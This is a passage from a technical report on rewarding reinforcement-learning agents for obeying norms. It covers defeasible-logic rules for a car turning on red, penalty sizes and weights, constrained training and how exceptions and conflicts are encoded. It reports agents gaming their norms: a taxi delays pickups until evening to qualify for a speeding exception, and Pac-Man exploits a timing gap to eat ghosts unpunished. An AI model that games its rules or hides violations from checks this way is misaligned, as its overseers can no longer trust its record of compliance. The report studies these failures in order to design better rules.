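| 3 | If you must not proceed, you must not turn right | O(¬proceed) ⇒O ¬turn_right |
| 4 | You may turn right on red if it is safe | red, safe ⇝O turn_right |
| 5 | A turn is safe unless something shows otherwise | ⇒C safe |
| 6 | Being within 1 metre of an object counts as unsafe | near →C ¬safe |

The norms as stated in words do not include rules 3 and 5, but the derivation needs them. A program can prove "do not turn right" only from a rule with that conclusion, and rule 1's conclusion is only "do not proceed". Rule 3 extends the prohibition to turning right, which is reasonable because, by rule 2, a car that turns right also proceeds. Rule 5 is needed because the norms define "unsafe" but not "safe". Neufeld uses the same pattern for the merchant, who counts as environmentally friendly until an act shows otherwise.

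To prove a conclusion, the program needs a rule for it whose conditions hold, and strict rules alone must not prove the opposite. The program also checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a condition that fails or is overridden by a stronger rule.

| | Object at 0.8 metres | Object at 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | red, near | red |
| Rule 6 | Fires: the turn is unsafe | Does not fire |
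| Rule 5 | Loses to rule 6, which is strict | Fires: the turn is safe |
| Rule 1 | Fires: the car must not proceed | Fires: the car must not proceed |
| Rule 4 | Does not fire, because "safe" is not provable | Fires and blocks rule 3 |
| Rule 3 | Fires: the car must not turn right | Its condition holds, but rule 4 defeats it |
| Verdict on turning right | Violation, so the agent gets the penalty | No violation, so the agent gets 0 |

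Rule 2 does not fire in either column because the program evaluates the turn before the car makes it, when "turn_right" is not yet a fact.

Small changes to these rules would produce wrong verdicts. If the designer wrote rule 4 with ⇒ instead of ⇝ and ranked it above rule 3, a safe junction would create an obligation to turn right. Neufeld's program also has rules that allow the agent only one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action forbids all others. The car would then get a penalty for waiting at a red light.

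The designer also has to choose the right conclusion for the program to check before it punishes an act. With the object at 3 metres, the program can still prove that the car must not proceed, and turning right counts as proceeding. If the program punished any act that fits a forbidden description, it would punish the safe turn. It therefore has to check whether turning right itself is forbidden. Driving straight on needs its own copy of rule 3, and because no permission covers it, the program penalises it at either distance.

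### The non-compliance function

Neufeld turns this question into a reward function. For a state s, an action a and a normative system N, the non-compliance function is

R(s, a) = p, if Th(s, N) ⊢ +∂O ¬a
R(s, a) = 0, otherwise

Th(s, N) is the set of rules for N together with the facts of state s. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and +∂O ¬a means that the prohibition of a is defeasibly provable. The penalty p is a negative number, and choosing its size is a separate problem. At each step of training, a translator turns the current state into facts and passes them with the rules to SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic. The program then checks only whether SPINdle's output includes the prohibition of the action the agent chose, and returns p if it does.

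This automates the decision of when to punish, because the designer never marks individual state-action pairs. If lawmakers raise the safe distance from 1 metre to 1.5, someone changes the definition of "near" and the prover derives the new verdicts, though the agent still has to be retrained. Exceptions can be added in the same way. For the small Pac-Man maze, Neufeld extended the benevolent system with an explicit permission to eat the ghost, and the trained agent's results became identical to those of an agent without norms.

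The function also needs little knowledge of the environment. Some temporal-logic methods, including one by Kasenberg and Scheutz that Neufeld discusses, require the designer to know how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The non-compliance function needs only a labelling, which assigns to each state the statements that are true in it, such as "red" and "near". Q-learning doesn't need the probabilities either, so the two can be used together in environments nobody has modelled. The tradeoff is that the function evaluates only the current action in the current state. If turning right now leads to an unavoidable violation two streets later, the function returns 0 for the turn, and the agent has to learn the connection from the later penalty.

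SPINdle's running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set, and it can handle thousands of rules in under three seconds. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi for two million steps, which would take more than two months if SPINdle took three seconds at each step. But the rule sets in these experiments are much smaller, and a designer can store each verdict so that SPINdle runs only once for each combination of labels and action.

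Under the "otherwise" clause of the definition, the function returns 0 when the agent complies. It also returns 0 if nobody wrote a rule for the case, or if two rules conflict and neither has priority, because the prover then proves neither conclusion. An agent with no penalties may therefore have complied with every rule or found a gap in the rules.

### Wrong labels

If a sensor reports that a cyclist is 3 metres away when the real distance is 0.8 metres, the prover correctly applies the rules to a false fact, and the agent gets no penalty for a dangerous turn. Someone can find the error by comparing the facts given to the prover with another record of the scene, such as a video, but not by inspecting the rules. This comparison is practical because the facts are a short list of words.

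Rule 5 adds to the danger because it counts a turn as safe by default when the sensor detects nothing. A cautious designer could instead require a positive label, such as "path clear", before a turn counts as safe. A broken sensor would then cause penalties for harmless turns, and the agent would learn to wait.

How often labels are wrong depends on where they come from. Alcaraz describes getting them from simple comparisons, such as the car's speed against the limit, and from functions that count nearby cars. For images, sound or text, Alcaraz suggests a separate AI system, such as a classifier or a large language model, which takes more computation. That system's errors can then affect the verdict. Labels can also be out of date by the end of a move, as when Pac-Man ran into a ghost just as the ghost became scared.

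Even with correct labels, an agent may be unable to learn to treat two cases differently if its features do not distinguish them. In the large Pac-Man maze, Neufeld permitted the agent to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The prover treated the two ghosts differently, but the agent estimated its Q-values from the number of ghosts one step away, whatever their colour. It ate 0.018 blue ghosts and 0.017 orange ones per game. The agent failed to use the permission because of its features, not because of a fault in the normative system. When Neufeld gave each ghost its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

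### Definitions that are too narrow or too wide

If violations are defined too narrowly, an agent can do things that any driver would call a violation while its violation count stays at zero. The rules above extend the prohibition on proceeding only to right turns. If the car can also make a U-turn, doing so on red incurs no punishment, so an agent trying to save time has a reason to make one. The definition of "unsafe" is also too narrow. A cyclist 3 metres away, riding towards the car at 5 metres a second, will reach it in 0.6 seconds, but the prover classifies the turn as safe. Neufeld presents the one-metre rule as only one of possibly many conditions for safety.

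The same rule is also too broad, because it counts lamp posts and parked cars as objects. On a narrow street, every right turn passes within a metre of something, so the permission never applies and the agent learns to wait at every red light. The violation count doesn't reveal this mistake either, since waiting is not a violation. A tester can find it only by setting up turns that people agree are lawful and checking whether the program punishes them.

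An exception that is too wide is harder to spot, because an agent can arrange to qualify for it. In one of Alcaraz's taxi games, the ban on speeding does not apply when the taxi is late, which is defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. The agent loses 1 point for each move with a passenger at normal speed and 0.5 when driving fast. In a version with no time penalty before the pick-up, the agent waited until evening and then drove fast. It recorded no violations and earned 140.5 points, the highest score possible without one.

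Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The designers could have defined "late" more carefully, for example by comparing the arrival time with the time the passenger requested. But Alcaraz doubts that care is enough, because conceptual flaws have repeatedly gone unnoticed in the history of computing. The taxi example supports this view. It has only three norms and ten definitions, yet the flaw became visible only in how the agent moved.

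### Legal terms with no sharp boundary

Some definitions cannot be right for every case, however carefully written. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture, and held that in such cases somebody has to choose whether the rule applies.

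Traffic law contains many such terms. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, examined Dutch traffic law and listed open texture, vagueness, exceptions, conflicts between rules and the need for common sense among the difficulties for a programmer. One Dutch provision forbids behaviour that causes or could cause danger on the road. No list of distances and speeds could replace it, because people can endanger each other in ways nobody has thought of yet.

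"Safe" in the red-light rule is open-textured, so people who agree on the facts and on the wording of the law can still disagree about the verdict. Rule 6 replaces it with a one-metre threshold that the law does not contain. A turn that passes 0.99 metres from a cyclist gets the full penalty, while one that passes at 1.01 metres gets none. If cutting close saves time, a well-trained agent will learn to pass at 1.01 metres.

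Correcting rule 6 would not end that disagreement, but because the limit is written down, people can see and debate it. A list of events or a reward function learned from drivers also contains a limit, though it may be hard to find in the learned function. A designer could make the penalty grow as the distance shrinks, which would remove the sudden jump at 1 metre. But this would also remove the yes-or-no verdict that the non-compliance function relies on, and somebody would still have to choose how quickly the penalty grows.

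### Several judges instead of one prover

When people disagree about a verdict, a designer can represent more than one point of view. In *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the closing chapter of a doctoral thesis, Chaput replaces the usual reward formula with several judges, which are programs that each assess the agent's conduct against one moral value. The agent learns from their combined judgements. Chaput tested two versions in a simulated energy grid, where agents choose how much energy to use on behalf of human users.

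In the first version, called LAJIMA, the judges apply logic rules. In the second, AJAR, each judge has a graph of arguments for and against the conduct, in which one argument can attack another. The program keeps the arguments that apply in the current state and works out which of them survive the attacks. Alcaraz, who also worked on AJAR, gives one way to turn the survivors into a score:

score = pros / (pros + cons), or ½ if there are neither

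Suppose a judge for environmental sustainability considers an appliance with high emissions. The argument "high gas emissions" counts against using it, so the score is 0. If the appliance rarely runs, the argument "not often activated" attacks the first one and removes it. That leaves no arguments for or against using the appliance, and the score rises to ½.

The agents learned from both kinds of judge, but *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* reports that the results could have been better, especially for LAJIMA, whose rules may have been too naive. LAJIMA also gave a fixed number of judgements, six here, whereas AJAR could use any number of arguments and so produced finer differences in reward. Chaput thinks the two methods can, in theory, express the same things, but argues that outsiders find AJAR's argument graphs easier to read and that a designer can stop a particular misbehaviour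 by adding one attack to the graph. He calls for a more exhaustive comparison of such methods.

AJAR gives a turn on red a score of 0.67 if two arguments favour it and one opposes it, and combines this score with the reward for the task. Alcaraz rejects such trade-offs for norms, so the judges in a newer design, π-NoCCHIO, answer yes or no. Models of several interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the state the agent has reached. The program merges these arguments into one graph per norm, then adds −1 to a separate objective for each applicable norm the agent has broken.

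In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi has stopped on a city street during working hours, beside a nearly empty car park. The norm is "do not stop on the road". The taxi company's model contributes the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm because taxis need to let passengers in and out. The police model adds the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the taxi company's argument. Nothing attacks the police argument, so it is accepted and the taxi company's argument is rejected. The norm therefore applies, and the taxi gets −1 for stopping.

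The red-light derivation has the same structure, with a prohibition, an exception and a fact that cancels the exception. A single theorem prover could reach the same verdict from the same norms, but the graph also records which party made each argument. When two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the parties decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle whether the norm applies, the program assumes that it does not, so the agent is not punished. The result is the same when two conflicting rules in SPINdle have equal strength.

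π-NoCCHIO also judges the state after the action, whereas the non-compliance function uses the state before it. If a cyclist enters the junction while the car is turning, a judgement made afterwards can take this into account. The car may then get a penalty for bad luck, but Q-values average over many attempts, so a turn that ends too close to somebody one time in ten costs a tenth of the penalty on average.

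In the first of Alcaraz's taxi games, the trained agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 points without a violation. This shows that an agent can learn from such verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the verdicts are fair, because no real taxi company or police force supplied the arguments. The extra judges do not remove the need for sharp limits either. In the example of the stopped taxi, a parking space counts as near if the car park is within 40 metres and has at least ten free spaces. A taxi company could accept every argument in the graph and still dispute the penalty because it objects to the 40-metre limit.

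## Deciding how large the punishment should be

Once a program can detect when a move breaks a norm, the designer must decide how large the penalty should be. If the agent adds its objectives together, its choices depend on the penalty multiplied by the weight. This product is the weighted penalty, written below without its minus sign, so a penalty of −50 and a weight of 3 give a weighted penalty of 150.

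### Penalties that work as prices

Eating a scared ghost earns Pac-Man 200 points. With a weighted penalty of 150, each ghost still brings a net gain of 50, so a well-trained Pac-Man keeps eating them. The penalty does change its behaviour a little, because each move loses 1 point and a detour of 100 moves to reach a ghost is no longer worthwhile. But Pac-Man still breaks the norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, much as a driver might accept a parking fine to avoid missing an appointment.

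The same thing happens in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents there under a norm against killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are an easy source of food. They estimated that each killing was worth about 2.5 points to the agent. The penalty for each killing was 10, but the lowest weight they tried, 0.1, reduced it to 1, less than the estimated gain. Agents trained with that weight still killed in 76% of episodes (complete runs of the game), compared with 95% for agents without any penalty. With the highest weights, killing almost disappeared.

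In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as a payment for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a detriment for doing something forbidden. A price should match the harm, because people will do the act whenever it is worth more to them than the price. A sanction only has to be large enough to make obeying the better choice, and beyond that its size has little effect. Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know which conduct is best, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm. The designer of "vegan" Pac-Man is in the second position, and doesn't have to work out how bad it is to eat a ghost. The weighted penalty only has to exceed 200, so 250 deters Pac-Man as well as 2,500 does.

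### How risk and delay raise the penalty

Comparing the penalty with the gain is enough only if the violation is certain. Suppose a shortcut gains a delivery robot 30 points and leads to a violation one time in ten. A weighted penalty of 200 then deducts only 20 points on average, so the robot takes the shortcut. The penalty has to exceed 300 before the average deduction outweighs the gain. If G is the gain and q the probability of a violation, the condition is

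weighted penalty > G / q

At a risk of 1%, the penalty must be more than 3,000 to deter the robot from taking the same shortcut. Whatever penalty the designer chooses, some risks are small enough for the robot to accept.

A designer can often avoid this problem by changing the norm. If the norm forbids the shortcut itself, taking it always violates the norm, so any weighted penalty above 30 is enough. Neufeld's rule against moving within a metre of another object works this way, because the car is penalised for passing too close whether or not it hits anything. But the rule also forbids close passes that would not have caused a collision.

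Discounting raises the required penalty further if the harm comes long after the decision that caused it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for an agent that, once it reaches an unsafe state, stays there and receives −C at every later step. An optimal policy always takes safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards for a single step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between the point of no return and the unsafe state. Suppose the rewards range from −1 to 10 and γ is 0.9. If the harm follows within 10 steps, C must exceed about 21.5. If it can take up to 30 steps, C must exceed about 250, because the agent has more time to collect rewards and discounts the harm more heavily.

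A related result concerns how much control the agent has over what happens to it. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy keep the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible. Their answer is

penalty > (R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are again the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest average time the agent can take to finish. C, which here stands for controllability, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of finishing safely. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a D of 50 steps, the penalty must exceed 100 in a world without chance, where C is 1. If chance reduces C to 0.1, the penalty must exceed 1,000.

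Designers can rarely calculate D and C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. In a small grid with a pool of lava, the agent learned larger penalties when the experimenters made its movements more random. But the result covers only unsafe states that end the run. A car that runs a red light usually drives on, and Pac-Man keeps playing after eating a ghost, so the formula does not apply to most of the norms discussed here.

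### Neufeld's theorem

Neufeld tries to avoid choosing a penalty size by proving that a policy that is maximally compliant under one negative penalty is maximally compliant under any other. A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, its expected total on the norm objective is at least as high as that of any other policy.

The proof is short. The non-compliance function returns p for each violation and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected total is p times the number of violations it can expect, with later violations discounted. If the penalty is q instead, the total is q times the same number. For every policy and every state s, therefore,

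V_p(s) = (p / q) × V_q(s)

Both penalties are negative, so p/q is positive. Multiplying every policy's total by the same positive number does not change which total is highest. Suppose three policies commit 0, 0.3 and 2 violations on average. Their totals are 0, −0.3 and −2 with a penalty of −1, and 0, −150 and −1,000 with a penalty of −500, so the first policy is best in both cases. Neufeld concludes that the size of the penalty does not matter and sets it to −1.

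The theorem compares policies only by their violations, so it does not cover cases where a violation also earns points. Once the agent adds the norm objective to its score, the size of the penalty matters again. Pac-Man gains a net 50 points per ghost whether the penalty is −1 with a weight of 150 or −150 with a weight of 1. The designer can safely fix the penalty at −1, but then has to find a weight above 200.

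The theorem also assumes that every violation has the same penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's penalties are 40 for crossing on red and 500 for hitting a person. Its northern route crosses two red lights, and its southern route crosses none but has a 10% chance of hitting somebody. The expected penalty is 80 for the northern route and 50 for the southern, so the southern route is better on the norm objective. Doubling both penalties gives 160 and 100, and the order stays the same, as the theorem predicts. Doubling only the penalty for hitting a person gives 80 and 100, which makes the northern route better. A third route with no violations would have a total of 0 and come first whatever the penalties were. The ratio between penalties therefore matters when the agent cannot comply fully, and Neufeld accepts that giving worse violations larger penalties would reopen the question of how large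 penalties should be.

Discounting also affects what "maximally compliant" means. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate violation counts as 1, while two violations ten steps later count as about 0.7 together. A maximally compliant policy will therefore commit the two later violations to avoid the immediate one. Changing the penalty doesn't change this, because it multiplies both totals by the same amount.

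### Computing a sufficient weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate the weight instead of guessing it. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best for at least one positive weight, using an algorithm called convex hull value iteration.
2. Pick out the policy with the highest ethical total and the one with the second highest.
3. Find the weight at which these two policies have the same combined total. Any larger weight makes the most ethical policy the best one overall.

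In the public civility game, the first step leaves three policies:

| Policy | Task total | Civility total | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Never hits the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

An agent that always uses the bin loses 0.84 task points compared with one that merely never hits the pedestrian, and gains 0.12 civility points. It therefore prefers the bin only if the weight on civility points exceeds 7 (0.84 / 0.12). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1, and an agent trained by Q-learning settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. A weight of 6 would have kept the pedestrian safe. The extra weight gets the agent to use the bin, which is praiseworthy but not required by the norm.

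A weight of 3 was enough in the simplified version of this game at the start of the report, but it would fail here. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.7, which shrinks the delayed reward for using the bin, and the pedestrian is in the way only half the time. A weight that works in one setting can therefore fail in another with the same norm, penalty and task.

Their proof that a sufficient weight exists uses the same division. Suppose an unethical policy earns more task points than the best ethical one. Its advantage on the task and its shortfall on the ethical objective are both fixed, so with a large enough weight, the shortfall times the weight exceeds the advantage. A finite environment has only finitely many policies (leaving out those that choose at random), so the designer can take the largest weight that any of them requires.

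The proof assumes that at least one policy never breaks a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend this assumption with the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Neufeld requires only a maximally compliant policy, one that does as well as possible on the norm objective, which exists even if every policy sometimes breaks a norm.

The required weight can still be very large. Suppose the most compliant policy commits one fewer violation per thousand runs than the next most compliant policy, but earns 5 fewer points per run. With a penalty of −1 per violation, the weight must exceed 5,000. Calculating the weight with convex hull value iteration in its basic form also requires the probability of each next state after each action, which the non-compliance function and Q-learning don't need. If the company changes the norms, the task rewards or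 the discount factor, someone has to recalculate the weight.

A very large weight can keep a robot from doing useful work, because few useful activities are free of risk. Suppose a delivery is worth 60 points and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation that the robot can't prevent. If the weighted penalty exceeds 6 million, the robot does best by never leaving the depot. Large penalties also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in the lava grid, and found that small ones produced agents that ended up in the lava, while large ones lengthened training.

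### Ranking the norm objective first

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by ranking the norm objective above the task. Neufeld uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, in which the agent shortlists the actions with the highest norm value before it considers the score. The method caps each objective at a threshold, above which improvement doesn't count. Norm values are never above 0, so with a threshold of 0 the cap has no effect and the ranking is strict. Pac-Man would then avoid eating a ghost whenever a more compliant move was available, whether the ghost was worth 200 points or 2 million.

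In the small maze, strict ranking and a weighted sum produced the same policy. In the large maze, where the agent estimates its Q-values from a few features, Pac-Man never left its starting position under strict ranking. Neufeld explains that Pac-Man had no chance of breaking a norm there, and left strict ranking out of the remaining tests in that maze.

Pac-Man could have kept moving without any risk of violating the norm, because ghosts become scared only when it eats a power pellet and it could have eaten ordinary food all game. It probably stood still because strict ranking treats even small estimation errors as real differences. In a table of exact values, several safe moves can have a norm value of exactly 0, and the score then decides between them. Estimated values almost never tie. If the estimate is −0.001 for stopping and −0.002 for moving north, only stopping makes the shortlist,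 and 97 food pellets have no effect on the choice.

A tolerance would prevent this. If the agent considers every action whose norm value is within 0.01 of the best, both stopping and moving north qualify, and the agent can use the score to choose. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes such a tolerance in its ranking and in its proof that learning converges. The designer must then choose the size of the tolerance, which again determines how much risk of a violation the agent will accept for the sake of its task.

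*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses thresholded ranking for a simulated car and notes that, because the threshold applies to each state separately, the method suits only problems that can tolerate small local imperfections. These can add up, so a car that accepts an extra 0.01 expected violations at every step may commit one more violation every hundred steps. Thresholded ranking also has weaker theoretical support than ordinary Q-learning, which relies on an equation that builds the value of each state from the best values of the states that follow. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this equation fails under thresholded ranking. No amount of training therefore guarantees that an agent will reach the best policy.

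### Absolute rules under uncertainty

Moral philosophy has a version of the same problem. Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, which amounts to ranking a norm strictly above everything else. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) ask how people should act under such a theory when they are unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind.

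In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory allows killing an attacker who means to murder the ten, but never an innocent person. The skier is probably a murderer but may be innocent. If any chance of innocence forbids the shot, the theory forbids almost all defensive killing, since nobody is ever completely certain that an attacker is guilty. Pac-Man faced a similar problem in the large maze, because even the smallest estimated risk of a violation outweighed anything it could gain in the game.

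The absolutist can instead allow the shot when the chance of innocence is below some limit, say 5%. Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who threatens a different group of ten. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, the limit permits each shot. But if the two chances are independent, shooting both has a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the limit forbids it.

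Setting a tolerance for each action leads to the same difficulty, as with the delivery robot whose 2% risks added up to about one injury a day. An absolutist might reply that the risk to each person should be judged separately, not added to the risks to others. That may be a defensible view of what one person owes another, but a city deciding whether to license the robot would surely want to know the daily total.

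### Setting a permitted violation rate

Constrained training puts the limit on the total. The designer states how often the agent may break a norm, and the training program finds the weight. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) use this method for characters in video games. After each round of training, the program compares the measured violation rate with the permitted one and adjusts the weight:

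new weight = old weight + η × (measured rate − permitted rate)

The weight never goes below zero, and η is a small number that sets how fast it changes. If the limit is 1% and the agent breaks the norm 4% of the time, the weight rises. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the weight falls, and the agent can focus more on its task. People who don't know what Q-values are can discuss whether a 1% limit is acceptable much more easily than whether a weight of 7.1 is.

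Roy and colleagues first tested how hard it is to find weights by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven runs met it, and many also did well at the task. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found some that worked, but each combination took three million steps of training.

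Learned weights did better, but with five requirements at once, the agent learned to satisfy all of them and stopped making progress towards the goal, much like the motionless Pac-Man. Roy and colleagues solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. It then met the five other requirements and completed the task. The same approach worked with four requirements in a larger game world, after up to 50 million steps.

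A norm that nobody may ever break has a permitted violation rate of zero. The measured rate can't be lower than that, so the weight can rise but never fall. If the agent cannot comply fully, the weight grows without limit. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. As the weight kept rising, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. When they scaled the weights to keep their sum bounded, training remained stable, and the agent recovered after they replaced the impossible requirement with a feasible one.

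Setting the limit to zero doesn't ensure zero violations, even when the task is possible. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained two standard constrained methods with that limit to steer a simulated robot around obstacles, and with both methods the robot still collided relatively often. An agent that estimated its own penalty collided far less often but got a lower task reward. Each group was promoting its own method, and the environments differ, so the two studies do not show which approach is better in general.

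Even when constrained training works, it limits only the average number of violations per episode. An agent allowed an average of half a violation per episode can commit one violation in every second episode, or five in every tenth episode. Singh and colleagues therefore compared learned weights with a method that sets a budget for each episode. The agent's game score counts almost in full as long as its killings stay within the budget, and almost disappears once they exceed it. Good behaviour in other episodes can't make up for the loss. The agent also sees its running total of violations, so it knows how much of the budget is left.

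They compared three agents with similar average scores:

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Killings per episode in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one killing per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Learned weight, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget made only a small difference here compared with the learned weight. The difference was bigger under a norm against cutting too much wood, where the agent with a budget committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the agent with a learned weight did so in 55%. The evidence for that norm is weaker because Singh and colleagues trained only three agents per setting and one run collapsed. The advantage seems to come from the budget itself, because when they gave an agent with fixed weights the same running totals, its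 worst episodes did not improve.

If the designer wants no killings at all, the choice of method matters less. With a budget of zero, the agent almost never killed and scored 30.9, about the same as agents with the highest fixed weights. An agent without norms scored 37.1, so complying lowered the score by about a sixth with either method.

A budget for violations also has to cover a set period. In a game, the obvious period is an episode. For a delivery robot, it could be a trip, a day or a year. If the robot makes fifty trips a day, allowing one violation per trip permits fifty times as many as allowing one per day. The same issue arises in Jackson and Smith's example of the two skiers, where the verdict depends on whether one judges the two shots separately or together.

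### Violations that go unpunished

So far the program has detected every violation. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) analysed what happens when the police miss some violations. A person who weighs a crime against its consequences considers the probability of punishment as well as its size. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a fine of 1,000 with a 10% chance of conviction deters as much as a fine of 100 that is certain.

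The same reasoning extends the condition for risky shortcuts. If d is the probability that the program detects a violation, then

weighted penalty > G / (q × d)

For the shortcut that gains 30 points and causes a violation one time in ten, the penalty has to grow as follows:

| Violations detected | Weighted penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 300 |
| Half | 600 |
| One in ten | 3,000 |
| None | No penalty is large enough |

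Halving the detection rate doubles the penalty needed. If detection falls to zero, the average punishment is zero however large the penalty is.

Becker's model fits reinforcement learning better than it fits people. He noted that offenders seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, which would mean that they like taking risks. Q-learning estimates averages, so it treats a likely small punishment and an unlikely large one the same if their averages are equal. Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, trained agents under norms that an enforcer checked only part of the time. The agents had to learn the probability of detection from experience. They discovered that violations benefited them when enforcement was lax, and violations became less attractive as enforcement became stricter.

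If running the theorem prover at every step is too slow, a designer can have the program check a random tenth of the steps and multiply the penalty by ten. The average punishment stays the same, but the agent will need more training because the punishments arrive less regularly.

This works only if the checks are random. Suppose a sensor recognises every cyclist by day and none at night, and the car drives equally often in both. The program detects half of all violations, so the designer doubles the penalty. The daytime penalty is now twice as large as necessary, but the car is still never penalised at night. If the car can tell day from night, it learns separate Q-values for each and keeps cutting in front of cyclists at night.

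Raising the penalty also increases the points lost to false alarms. Suppose that a lawful right turn gains the car 5 points and that the program wrongly labels it a violation 1% of the time. With a weighted penalty of 300, the car loses an average of 3 points per turn to false alarms, so it still turns. With a penalty of 600 it loses 6, so it stops making the lawful turn. Better labels would solve both problems without changing the penalty.

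Neufeld saw an agent learn to exploit a gap in detection. In this experiment, a program enforced the norms by removing forbidden moves from Pac-Man's options, rather than through penalties, in both training and test games. The program judged each move before Pac-Man made it, so it missed cases where Pac-Man and a ghost reached the power pellet at the same moment and the ghost became scared only as Pac-Man ran into it. Pac-Man still earned 200 points for eating the ghost, and it learned to make this happen. It ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the program reported no violations. A larger penalty would not have helped, since the program would never have applied it. After Neufeld added a norm that kept Pac-Man out of the power pellet's cell, Pac-Man ate no ghosts.

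## Exceptions, conflicts and duties that follow a violation

Arnold and colleagues claimed that utility functions cannot reproduce a legal framework, which is a stronger objection than that they are hard to read. If the claim is right, a designer could detect every violation, choose large enough penalties and still fail to encode the law. There is a proof of the claim for one kind of norm.

### Norms about combinations of choices

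Suppose a delivery robot keeps alternating between two corridors. In each corridor it can keep left or right, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The building has the rule "keep left in both or right in both", so that people know what to expect. Keeping left or right earns the robot a reward of L1 or R1 in the first corridor, and L2 or R2 in the second.

| Policy | Reward per round | Complies? |
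|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | L1 + L2 | Yes |
| Right, then right | R1 + R2 | Yes |
| Left, then right | L1 + R2 | No |
| Right, then left | R1 + L2 | No |

The two consistent policies together earn L1 + L2 + R1 + R2, and so do the two inconsistent ones. Suppose both consistent policies are best and earn M points each. The inconsistent policies then also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M and are also best. Discounting only multiplies the second corridor's rewards by a constant, so the argument still holds.

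Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for the mirror-image rule, under which the agent must choose differently in the two places. A Markov reward function depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The proofs in their appendix show that changing the discount factor, or the chances of moving between the two places, would not help.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that a Markov reward function can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal if and only if the designer can list the acceptable actions for each state separately and every combination of listed actions is acceptable. The corridor rule fails this condition because both sides are acceptable in each corridor, but two of the four combinations are not.

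Under one familiar rule of this kind, an official may choose either of two fair procedures but must use the same one for every applicant. To see how often the problem arises, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function. Because the sets were random, the experiment does not show how often real norms have this problem.

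A designer who only wants the robot to comply can get around the proof by rewarding it for keeping left. The robot will then keep left in both corridors and never break the rule, but the reward function now encodes a stricter rule. If keeping right in both corridors became quicker, the robot would lose points for a lawful choice, and an auditor reading the rewards would conclude that the building requires people to keep left.

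The same thing happens with the weaker rule "do not keep right in both corridors", which allows three policies. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right ranks the forbidden policy last, but the robot will use only one of the three permitted policies, keeping left in both corridors.

### Adding memory

The proof depends on how the designer describes the states. If the robot's state also records which side it kept to in the first corridor, the second corridor becomes two different states. The program can penalise keeping right in one and keeping left in the other, so both consistent policies score 0 and both inconsistent ones score −1.

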